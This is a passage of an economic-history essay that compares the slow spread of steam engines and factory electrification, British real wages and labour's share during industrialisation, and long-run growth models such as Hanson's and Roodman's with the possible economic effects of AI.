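with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. In Watt's engine, steam entered at about 100°C, or 373 degrees above absolute zero. If the condenser was at 40°C, or 313 degrees, even a perfect engine could have turned only 16 percent of the heat into work. Steam at 160 pounds per square inch, the pressure in a triple-expansion engine of 1890, is at about 188°C, which raises the limit to 32 percent.

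Engineers could therefore raise the limit by using hotter steam, but hotter steam is at higher pressure and needs stronger boilers. Efficiency could never exceed 100 percent, and Newcomen's engine started at 0.5 percent, so the largest possible improvement was a factor of 200, or fewer than eight doublings. Engineers had already achieved more than five of those doublings by the early twentieth century.

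This ceiling applied only to fuel. The capital cost of a steam engine fell from £60 per horsepower in 1830 to £25 in 1870 and £15 in 1910, according to Crafts.

### Why the loops did not run away

The limit on efficiency explains why fuel savings eventually slowed, but not why they came slowly at first, when Watt's engine reached 2 or 3 percent efficiency and the limit for its steam was around 16 percent.

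One reason is that the feedback loops through materials were weak. Suppose that pumping makes up a tenth of the cost of coal, and coal makes up half the cost of running an engine. A new design that cuts the cost of engine power by 10 percent then makes coal 1 percent cheaper, which cuts the cost of engine power by another 0.5 percent. The next round adds 0.025 percent. The total saving is about 10.5 percent, so the feedback adds only a twentieth to the original improvement, far too little to make improvement run away.

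The loop through science could have been stronger, but every step needed a person with the right idea, and people were slow and often wrong. The compound engine, which uses the same steam first in one cylinder and then in a second, shows how long this could take. Jonathan Hornblower built one in the 1780s, but it was no more efficient than Watt's engine. Arthur Woolf later tried using high-pressure steam. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume, so he made the first cylinder far too small, and when the engine failed he searched for a leak that did not exist. He eventually got the design to work, but it was expensive and few people in Britain bought it. John Elder, a Glasgow engine builder in contact with scientists in the new field of thermodynamics, made it succeed at sea in the 1850s. One of his ships used 25 percent less coal than an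 equivalent ship with single-cylinder engines.

Better engines also depended on other inventions. Woolf used high-pressure steam in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills could not use it profitably until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. A better design did not improve existing engines, and owners had little reason to buy a new engine while their old one still worked.

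### How slowly steam spread

If steam's feedback had been strong enough to cause a runaway, the growth rate of steam power should have kept rising. The records that Crafts uses cover British horsepower from 1760 to 1907:

| Year | Steam | Water | Wind | Steam's share | Growth of steam since previous date (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% | – |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% | 5.0 |
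| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 47% | 5.2 |
| 1870 | 1,668,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 87% | 6.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% | 4.9 |

The 1870 figure for steam counts only engines in use. An older count gives 2,060,000, which would make growth a little faster before 1870 and slower afterwards. On either count, steam power grew roughly exponentially for a century and a half. Growth sped up slightly in the mid-nineteenth century, when high-pressure engines spread, then slowed again.

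Water power kept growing alongside steam for more than a century. It needed no fuel, and steam did not get cheaper for a long time. In a Lancashire textile mill, one steam horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. In most parts of the United States, steam became cheaper than water for manufacturers only in the 1850s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

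Bottomley, a historian at Cardiff University, argues instead that British firms adopted steam more widely than historians had thought and that it sustained the Industrial Revolution, though he grants that the data remain limited. More engines in the early decades would shorten the delay, but it would take a very large number to remove it, because steam's share of national income was so small before 1830.

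### The electrification of factories

The electrification of American factories is the best-documented case of a similar delay. The economic historian Paul David used it in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. He pointed out that Edison's first power stations were as recent in 1900 as the first microprocessors were in 1990. Only 3 percent of homes had electric light in 1900 (Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

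Factories were just as slow to adopt electric motors. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) estimates that electric motors supplied under 0.5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

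The way factories distributed power explains much of the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, which drove them through leather belts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

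Factory owners brought in electricity by stages:

1. They replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. They divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft.
3. They gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

Most of the benefit came with the third stage, when managers could rearrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Factories could also be lighter and single-storey, because they no longer had to support heavy shafting. But taking full advantage of these changes often meant building a new factory, which was unprofitable while the old one still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design such factories for each industry. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies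 spread.

David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tested David's account using reports from 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. He compared changes in each mill after it electrified with changes in mills that had not, so the results cannot be explained only by electrified mills having always had better managers. Electrification raised output per worker by 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than mills that also kept steam or water power. Extra machines and power explained little of the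 gain, so Damron attributes it mainly to better factory layouts, although his records do not describe the layouts directly.

He also found that distance from power plants and lack of capital held adoption back. Among factories in other industries, those within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity. Corporations were more likely to use it than individual owners or partnerships, mainly because they had more capital.

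Damron's estimate is far too small to explain the boom of the 1920s by itself. If electrifying made a factory 9 percent more productive, and another 30 percent of factories electrified during the decade, manufacturing productivity would have risen by less than 3 percent. It rose by 76 percent. Factories that already had motors may have gained much more when they rebuilt around them, and new factories may have gained more than old cotton mills could. David and Wright also partly credit the end of mass immigration from Europe, which pushed wages up sharply, so employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. Electrification is therefore good evidence that a new technology can take decades to raise productivity, but weaker evidence that a boom on the scale of the 1920s will follow.

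David did not assume the payoff would be automatic. He wrote that the necessary changes in buildings, skills, laws and habits typically take "decades, rather than years", and that firms can waste resources on approaches they later abandon.

### What came after steam

Steam contributed less to British growth after 1870, but other technologies followed and kept growth above its pre-industrial rate. A study cited by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2018) credits electricity and the internal combustion engine with 30 percent of American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. Chemical companies developed continuous processes, many of which relied on electricity for heat and control.

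These technologies were just starting to improve as steam neared its limits. Karl Benz's petrol engine of 1886 was less than 5 percent efficient, well below the best steam engines of the day, but petrol engines reached about 30 percent by the 1950s. Steam also helped its successors develop, because steam engines turned the first power-station generators and the theory of heat that engineers had developed for steam applied equally to engines that burned fuel inside the cylinder.

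The technologies that succeeded steam in Britain and America came from people who kept inventing. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a new method of invention. If he is right, AI could speed up the arrival of its own successors, and growth could stay high even after the gains from using AI itself have faded.

### What AI shares with steam and what it may lack

AI needs physical infrastructure, as steam did, and building chip factories, data centres and power stations takes time. But a better algorithm can run on chips that are already installed, whereas a better engine design usually meant buying a new engine. Improvements in AI software can therefore spread much faster than improvements in steam engines did.

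AI also needs complementary inventions. A firm that adds an AI system to its existing procedures may gain as little as a factory that swapped its steam engine for one big motor. Kishtainy also points out that much of the economy is physical, and that AI alone cannot cut hair or calm a crying toddler. Such work would need capable robots, a separate invention with its own costs and delays.

The clearest difference is that AI can suggest and test improvements to AI, so it may do the work of inventors, whose supply limited every one of steam's feedback loops. Some delays would remain, because AI researchers need time and computing power for their experiments, just as Cornish engineers often had to run an engine for months before they could judge a change.

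AI also has no known equivalent of Carnot's limit. Physicists have calculated the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, but that does not determine how many operations a model needs to learn a task. Some minimum number of operations must exist, because learning requires computation, but nobody knows how far today's algorithms are from it. Palmer's mistake in 1838 is a reason to distrust limits calculated before the theory is sound.

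## What happened to wages and jobs in industrialising Britain

The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the slums of 1840s Manchester in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* and thought that industrialists grew rich on the misery of their workers. Carl Benedikt Frey used the figures for that period as a warning about AI in *The Technology Trap* (2019), a history of automation.

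Some historians think wages rose much faster than 12 percent, and almost everyone now thinks output per worker rose more slowly than 46 percent.

### How historians build a real-wage series

A real wage is money pay divided by a price index, so it measures what the pay could buy. Historians build a series in four steps:

1. They collect pay records and convert them into weekly or yearly earnings. A day rate gives a year's income only if they also know how many days people worked, which few records show.
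2. They average the earnings across occupations, giving more weight to the larger ones.
3. They choose a typical worker's basket of food, fuel, clothing and rent, and follow its cost from year to year.
4. They divide the earnings by the cost of the basket.

Estimates of real wage growth can depend heavily on the basket of goods used to measure prices. Suppose money earnings rise 40 percent, food prices rise 30 percent and all other prices fall 30 percent. If food takes two thirds of the budget, the basket costs 10 percent more and real wages rise 27 percent. If food takes half, the basket costs the same as before and real wages rise 40 percent.

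Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), the source of the 12 percent figure, covers the average earnings of men and women in manual work from 1770 to 1870. Allen kept Feinstein's money earnings but used a different price index, which raises the gain for 1780–1840 to 18 percent. Clark's *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) uses the wages of building workers, for which records span eight centuries. A later series by Clark shows real wages rising 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used workers hired by the year, to avoid guessing at days worked, and found a rise of 35 percent.

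Real wages rose faster than output per worker on Clark's series, but less than a third as fast as output per worker on Feinstein's. Most of the disagreement comes from the price index. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen compared the sources behind the two indices item by item. He accepted some of Clark's changes, rejected many others and combined the best parts of both into a new index that is much closer to Feinstein's. Allen also notes that real wage growth pauses even on Clark's index, though less markedly.

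Estimates of average wages also depend on which occupations they include. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed after 1805, which lowers any average that includes them. A series based on building workers leaves them out.

The gap between output growth and wage growth also depends heavily on the dates chosen. Crafts recalculated Allen's 46 percent by the same method and got 39. He then combined Allen's wage series with the newer output estimates of Broadberry and his co-authors. On these figures, output per worker rose 38 percent between 1780 and 1840, and real wages rose 21 percent. If the period ends in 1850 instead, the gains are 48 and 42 percent, because real wages rose 17 percent in the 1840s alone. Between 1800 and 1850, both rose by 36 percent. The pause in wage growth was a real hardship for people who worked through it, but it is weak evidence of a lasting shift in who benefits from growth,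 because it disappears when the end date moves by ten years.

### Whether employers kept the difference

Workers compare their wages with the price of bread and rent. Employers compare the same wages with the price of whatever the workers make. Economists call wages measured in the second way real product wages, and these determine labour's share of national income:

labour's share = real product wage ÷ output per worker

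If both rise 20 percent, the share stays the same. It falls only if product wages lag behind output.

When Allen wrote in 2009, historians had no annual price index for everything Britain produced, so he had to divide wages by the cost of living instead. Crafts was able to use that index and kept Allen's money wages, so his different result does not come from a more optimistic wage series. The first three columns of this table are index numbers that start at 100 in 1770.

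| Year | Output per worker | Real wage (cost of living) | Real product wage | Labour's share, Crafts (%) | Labour's share, Allen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 | 60.7 | 49.9 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 | 65.3 | 47.4 |
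| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60.2 | 44.4 |

Crafts estimates that labour's share of income fell in the late eighteenth century and recovered in the early nineteenth, when Allen estimates that it fell steeply. Allen had anticipated part of this objection by recalculating the share from money values, and he still found a decline, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But Allen's later work, which uses tables of social classes and their incomes from the period, puts labour's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

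Profits grew from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, while landowners' rent fell from 22 to 9 percent. Crafts therefore sees a transfer from the old rich to the new rich, with little change in the workers' share.

Living standards still lagged behind output until the 1840s, even though employers were not keeping a growing share of income. The cotton cloth that British workers made became much cheaper, but the food they bought did not. Foreigners as well as British consumers gained from the cheaper cloth. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell 44 percent relative to the price of imports, so a bale of cloth bought much less foreign grain, sugar or raw cotton.

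### Slow growth, population and war

Wages could not have risen much in the early decades, no matter how the country divided its income, because labour productivity grew so slowly. ITIF points out that it grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830, which matches Crafts's estimate.

The table above shows that if real wages had kept up with output per worker from 1770, they would have been only 4 percent higher in 1820 than they actually were. By 1840 the shortfall was 13 percent. Slow growth therefore explains the first fifty years well, but it is a poorer explanation for the 1820s and 1830s, when output had begun to grow faster and wages fell further behind.

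Population growth also held wages down. It rose from about 0.36 percent a year before 1770 to 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites estimates that the earlier economy could sustain population growth of slightly less than 0.5 percent a year without wages falling. By 1820 Britain had about 35 percent more people than that rate would have produced. If wages had still responded to population as they did in earlier centuries, the extra people would have lowered them by about a quarter. Instead, wages rose 12 percent. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) treats slow wage growth under such pressure as a good outcome.

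Britain was also at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) blames war and tariffs on imported grain for the high food prices of the period, and concludes that politicians harmed workers more than machines did. ITIF adds bad harvests and the cost of servicing the war debt after 1815. The timing of wage growth fits the tariff explanation, since Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept out cheap grain, in 1846, in the middle of the decade when real wages jumped.

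Allen thinks these events were incidental, because his model reproduces the pause without them. In the model, firms could hardly substitute between machines and workers. He puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, so a 10 percent change in the cost of capital relative to labour changed the ratio of machines to workers by only about 2 percent. New technology therefore raised output only if the country also built more mills, houses and docks. Capital was scarce, so profits rose. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers saved almost nothing, so investment rose as profits did, from 6 percent of national income in 1760 to about 11 percent in the 1830s. By mid-century the country had enough capital to match its technology, and wages began to rise with output.

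When Allen removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages kept up with output. Population growth was therefore necessary for the pause but could not have caused it alone.

The model's weakness is that Allen fitted it to a labour share that fell from 68 percent in 1770 to 58 percent in 1860. Crafts puts the share at 61 and 60 percent in those years, which leaves a much smaller fall to explain. The model's account of the recovery may still be right, since new mills and railways needed people to build and run them.

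### Weavers and spinners

Employment in Britain rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and The Economist reports that unemployment generally stayed modest. The economy also added better jobs. Crafts cites figures in which the lower middle class grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. Workers in particular trades suffered the worst losses.

MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) summarises an article by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on handloom weavers. Weavers gained from machines at first, because mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and plentiful, and merchants needed more people to weave it. Weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820.

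Then factories began to install power looms. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, one power loom could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 people weaving by hand. Handloom weavers earned about 240 pence a week in 1806, twice as much as cotton factory workers. In 1820 they earned 99 pence, about a quarter less than factory workers, and by 1830 their pay was back at 75 pence. In real terms, it fell to about a quarter of its peak and then kept falling.

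Most weavers stayed in the trade anyway, and their number did not decline until the 1830s. Before then, the collapse showed up in pay rather than in the number of jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson give several reasons why weavers stayed. Factories did not grow fast enough before 1820 to employ many of them, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Spinning, the obvious alternative, was already mechanised. Some weavers also refused factory work because it was dangerous and they would lose control over their hours.

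The power loom probably does not account for the whole fall in pay. Pay began to fall when factory weaving was still new, and high wages had drawn many people into a trade they could practise at home. More than 350,000 men served in the army and navy at the height of the war, and many needed work after 1815. In two Lancashire towns, weaving families' earnings halved in the five years from 1814.

Factory owners gained the most, making large profits as the cotton industry grew from about 1 percent of British GDP in the early 1780s to at least 7 percent in 1813. People who bought cloth gained from lower prices. Factory workers gained little, since their real wages hardly rose between 1806 and 1835.

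The collapse changed the mind of David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* accepting that machines could raise a country's income and still leave workers worse off.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology raises wages only if it creates new tasks for people or new demand in related industries, and if workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Neither condition held for the weavers. The power loom created some jobs, such as repairing looms, but far fewer than it destroyed, and workers could not vote or legally bargain as a group.

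Both conditions improved later. Other kinds of factory work expanded from the 1820s. Parliament gave seats to industrial cities such as Manchester in 1832, and in 1833 it passed a Factory Act that provided for inspectors to enforce limits on child labour. The new factory tasks explain the timing of the recovery better than political power does, because real wages took off in the 1840s, while many working men could not vote until after the reform of 1867. Political reform may have done more to improve working conditions and secure the later wage gains than to start those gains.

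Hand-spinners lost their work earlier, and historians have paid them less attention. Research by Benjamin Schneider, described in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, found that machines eliminated hand-spinning in little more than fifty years. Hand-spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children, or 8 percent of the whole population. The mills and looms created new jobs, but often for people other than the former spinners. Some spinners moved into weaving, many found only seasonal farm work, and others found no work.

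### Labour shortages and threshing machines

In the weavers' case, a new machine reduced the demand for workers. On British farms during the wars with France, a shortage of workers came first. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2026), in *Fighting for Growth*, studied whether this shortage led farmers to buy labour-saving machines.

The three economists needed a labour shortage unrelated to local farming. Simply comparing places with few workers to places with many could mislead, because a prosperous district might have both high wages and money to spend on machines without one causing the other. Royal Navy recruitment created such a shortage. The navy grew from about 16,000 sailors to about 150,000 during the wars, taking in untrained men as well as seamen, some of them by force.

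Warships usually needed water 10 to 15 metres deep to anchor, so naval recruiting parties could reach villages near deep water much more easily than villages on shallow estuaries. Voth and colleagues looked only at places within 15 kilometres of the coast, and compared those equally far from the shore but at different distances from deep water. *Labor shortages and industrial advancement* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of two parishes in north-east England that were similar in size and economy in 1801. Lesbury faced the deep North Sea, while North Ferriby lay on the shallow Humber. The navy recruited in Lesbury, which later had four labour-saving machines to North Ferriby's one.

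The economists measured recruitment from army enlistment records and the navy's crew lists, which covered more than 95,000 sailors on 263 ships. They counted nearly 4,900 machines listed in newspaper advertisements for farm sales. They classed threshing machines and horse-drawn rakes as labour-saving, but put turnip cutters in a separate group because they helped to produce more animal feed but needed extra workers.

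Places where the navy recruited more heavily had more labour-saving machines but no comparable increase in other machines. An increase in recruitment of one standard deviation, a measure of how much places typically differed, raised the number of labour-saving machines by 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations. The effect was larger where skilled mechanics were common.

If deep water had mattered because it brought trade and made farmers richer, those farmers should have bought more turnip cutters too. Nearness to deep water also predicted recruitment by the navy but not by the army, as we would expect if the depth mattered because of warships. The study is therefore strong evidence that scarce labour caused farmers to adopt machines. But it only covers the adoption of machines on coastal farms, so it doesn't show why anyone invented factory machines such as the power loom.

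Farmers had bought threshing machines to replace men away at war, and mechanisation continued after the men came home. Places that had adopted more machines during the war later produced better ones, and their workers left farming sooner. But the machines could also compete with labourers for work. Threshing by hand had been the main winter work of many farm labourers, and the spread of the machines helped to provoke the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, in which labourers smashed threshing machines.

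For AI, the first half of this sequence suggests that countries with ageing populations and scarce workers will adopt it sooner, and with less harm to wages. Caprettini draws some reassurance from this for countries short of workers. But threshing machines were expensive and made sense mainly when labourers were hard to hire. If an AI system costs far less than a person who does the same work, firms have a reason to adopt it even where workers are plentiful. The riots also show that a labour shortage at the time of adoption does not protect workers after the shortage ends.

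### What wage averages leave out

In a June 2026 Financial Times column describing Schneider's research, Sarah O'Connor argues that wage series are the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. The data are patchy, and Britain then had neither universal suffrage nor a modern welfare state, so there is little reason to expect wages to behave the same way now. The series also leave out much of what people fought over, including child labour, hours, health and independence. O'Connor recommends novels of the period, such as Elizabeth Gaskell's *North and South*, as a guide to how people experienced the change.

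Some of what the wage series leave out can be measured in other ways. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) point out in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* that higher wages came with longer hours, often in appalling conditions, and with the risks of city life. They cite an estimate that burning coal explains a third of the extra mortality in nineteenth-century British towns.

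Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*, a set of slides from 2018, gives life expectancy at birth in different kinds of place:

| Place | Years of life expected, 1811–20 | Years of life expected, 1861–70 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, but the national average hardly changed in fifty years because so many people left the countryside for towns, where lives were shorter. A labourer's move to Manchester for higher pay would appear in the wage series as a gain, even though it lowered his life expectancy.

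These figures support O'Connor's complaint about averages more than they support giving up on numbers. Schneider's estimate that one woman or child in six lost an occupation is also a statistic, and it shows the harm because it covers one group of workers. Novels can't show how many people suffered such a loss, though they can describe it vividly.

### How much of this applies to AI

Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that raises productivity quickly while sharply cutting labour's share of income. Critics of AI pessimism like to quote this conclusion, but if Britain never went through rapid, economy-wide automation, optimists can't use its history to show that workers would come through such a change unharmed.

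In Allen's account, British wages eventually recovered because firms needed workers to run the new mills and railways, so more capital made labour scarce. Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the July 2026 statement on AI, thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, would break this link. He told Knowable Magazine that it could leave few economic roles that only people can fill, and that wages could fall significantly unless governments step in. If so, further investment would add to the supply of substitutes for workers instead of making their labour scarce.

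David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful. He argues that AI could help restore the middle-skill jobs that computers have eliminated since the 1980s, by letting people with less training take on work that now requires a doctor, lawyer or engineer. In one study he cites, health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound used an AI tool to record high-quality images of patients' lungs.

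The two disagree mainly about how much of a job AI will take over. Autor's health worker still examines the patient, and gains because the tool makes that work more valuable. Korinek describes systems that make the worker's judgement unnecessary. Handloom weavers went through something like both, first when machines made yarn for them and then when machines took over the weaving. They prospered for about a generation, roughly the time between the two inventions. AI companies release new models every few months, so an occupation that gains from one AI system may have much less time before another can do the rest of the job.

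## Whether one past acceleration of growth makes another likely

Nobody can estimate how often events like Britain's industrialisation happen from that one case. Economists who treat it as a precedent for explosive growth therefore fit a curve to how growth in world GDP has sped up since the start of farming or earlier. For most of history, world GDP grew mainly because the population grew.

### Hanson's growth modes

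*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes history as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady percentage growth rate. In each transition, a faster-growing way of producing things starts small and eventually dominates the economy. Hanson took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest population figures, and fitted a model with three modes to 54 data points going back 2 million years.

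| Mode | Time for output to double | Date it began to dominate | Doublings of world output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times faster than the farming economy. If a fourth mode of growth were faster by a similar factor, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. In another version of the paper, Hanson writes that the record only "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century.

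The forecast depends heavily on how the model joins the growth modes together. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds up four exponential curves, and it fit the data almost as well as the model he prefers, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7 percent. In the simpler model, the doubling time of the next mode ranges from less than three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19 percent a year, while a two-week doubling time means that output grows millions of times over within a year.

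Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. The simpler model's accuracy is impressive, but industrial growth was already well under way by 1900, so the test shows only that the model can extend an existing growth mode, not that it can predict a new one.

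Another problem with the preferred model is that its industrial mode grows almost 12 percent a year, which doubles output about every six years. When Hanson was writing, world output was doubling about every 15 years. He explained the gap by saying that the world was still in a slow transition. If so, growth should have kept rising, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

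### Roodman's single curve

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to describe the whole record with one equation. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the relationship

growth rate = s × (world output)^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. The usual explanation for a positive B is that a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas.

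Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data for 10,000 BC to 2019. At that value, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, such as from 2 to 2.9 percent a year. His full model also lets productive capacity decay and adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward into later centuries. He used it to simulate 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. The economy took off before 3000 BC in some of them and had still not taken off by AD 5000 in others. Actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

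When Roodman ran the model forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance of growth reaching at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plainer account of the work, Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation leaves out something that matters when growth is very fast, such as the time new ideas take to spread or the limited flow of energy the Earth receives from the sun. In one simulation, he added natural resources that production uses up, and output still accelerated towards an explosion but then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible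 cause of another explosion.

### The nineteenth century and the slowdown since

Roodman also tested whether his model would have predicted the Industrial Revolution. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and projected output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the projections. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the model each time to include the earlier dates. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) calls the episode almost perfectly on trend, but relies on a crude graph with logarithmic scales. On a graph that covers so wide a range, output could be well above the trend and still look close to the line.

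Since 1960 the error has been in the other direction, because growth has not accelerated as much as the model predicts. Roodman accepts this failure but thinks it is too early to say whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

For the years after 1950, he prefers to use one observation per decade, because yearly figures include short-term swings that could hide the long-run trend. In a version of the series that goes back a million years, this switch from yearly figures moves the median projected date of the explosion from 2060 to 2041.

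The projected date also moves later as new data arrive. When Roodman ended his preferred data series in 2000, the median projection for the explosion was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047.

Earlier curves of this kind have already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, an exact date they probably meant as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for world output reached infinity in 2004. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports a hyperbola that accounts for 99.56 percent of the variation in world GDP between AD 1 and 1973 but reaches infinity in 1987. A curve that closely fits past growth can therefore still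 forecast badly, even a few years ahead.

The result also depends on which centuries the calculation uses. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth between AD 1 and 500 points to an explosion between 1700 and 2000, while growth between 500 and 1000 points to one around 2100.

### Guesswork in the early data

These curves depend on reliable figures for ancient times, and Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argues that none exist. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the data behind a well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population growth had sped up as the population rose. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

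Roodman took his population figures for the same period from the source that Kremer used. For 10,000 BC he assumed 4 million people living on $400 a year each, an estimate of bare subsistence. From AD 1 he used Angus Maddison's income estimates. Broadberry says in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that these contain a good deal of "guesstimation" before 1870. To fill the gaps between Maddison's early dates, Roodman assumed that income per head rose and fell with population. He acknowledges as a flaw that his series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death is thought to have raised incomes in Europe.

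Much of the evidence for acceleration before 1500 depends on a few uncertain numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated the question with Garfinkel, uses the population in AD 1 as an example. If the population grew fivefold over the next 1,700 years, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 100, which is plausible without any acceleration. Christiano thinks the estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

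Garfinkel also fitted a curve to the population figures up to 1700, leaving out industrialisation. His estimate of the exponent that Roodman calls B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are consistent with exponential growth.

Roodman tested how much errors in the early data matter. He multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7 and later ones by smaller amounts, then repeated the exercise dividing instead of multiplying. The median explosion date moved only to 2043 or 2050, so his result would hold if historians had consistently overestimated or underestimated early output. The test does not cover errors that differ from date to date, such as a figure that is too high for AD 1 and too low for 1500, and those are the errors that could create a false acceleration.

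### A single change of phase

Garfinkel thinks a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as millennia of accelerating growth. Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly all energy came from plants and muscles, most people farmed, and organised research hardly existed. These things changed within a few centuries, and growth then moved to a higher rate. Clark's estimates in *The Industrial Revolution* support a sudden change, with growth in the efficiency of the English economy rising from nearly zero to nearly 1 percent a year within about 50 years of 1800. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity began to rise around 1600, which suggests a slower change.

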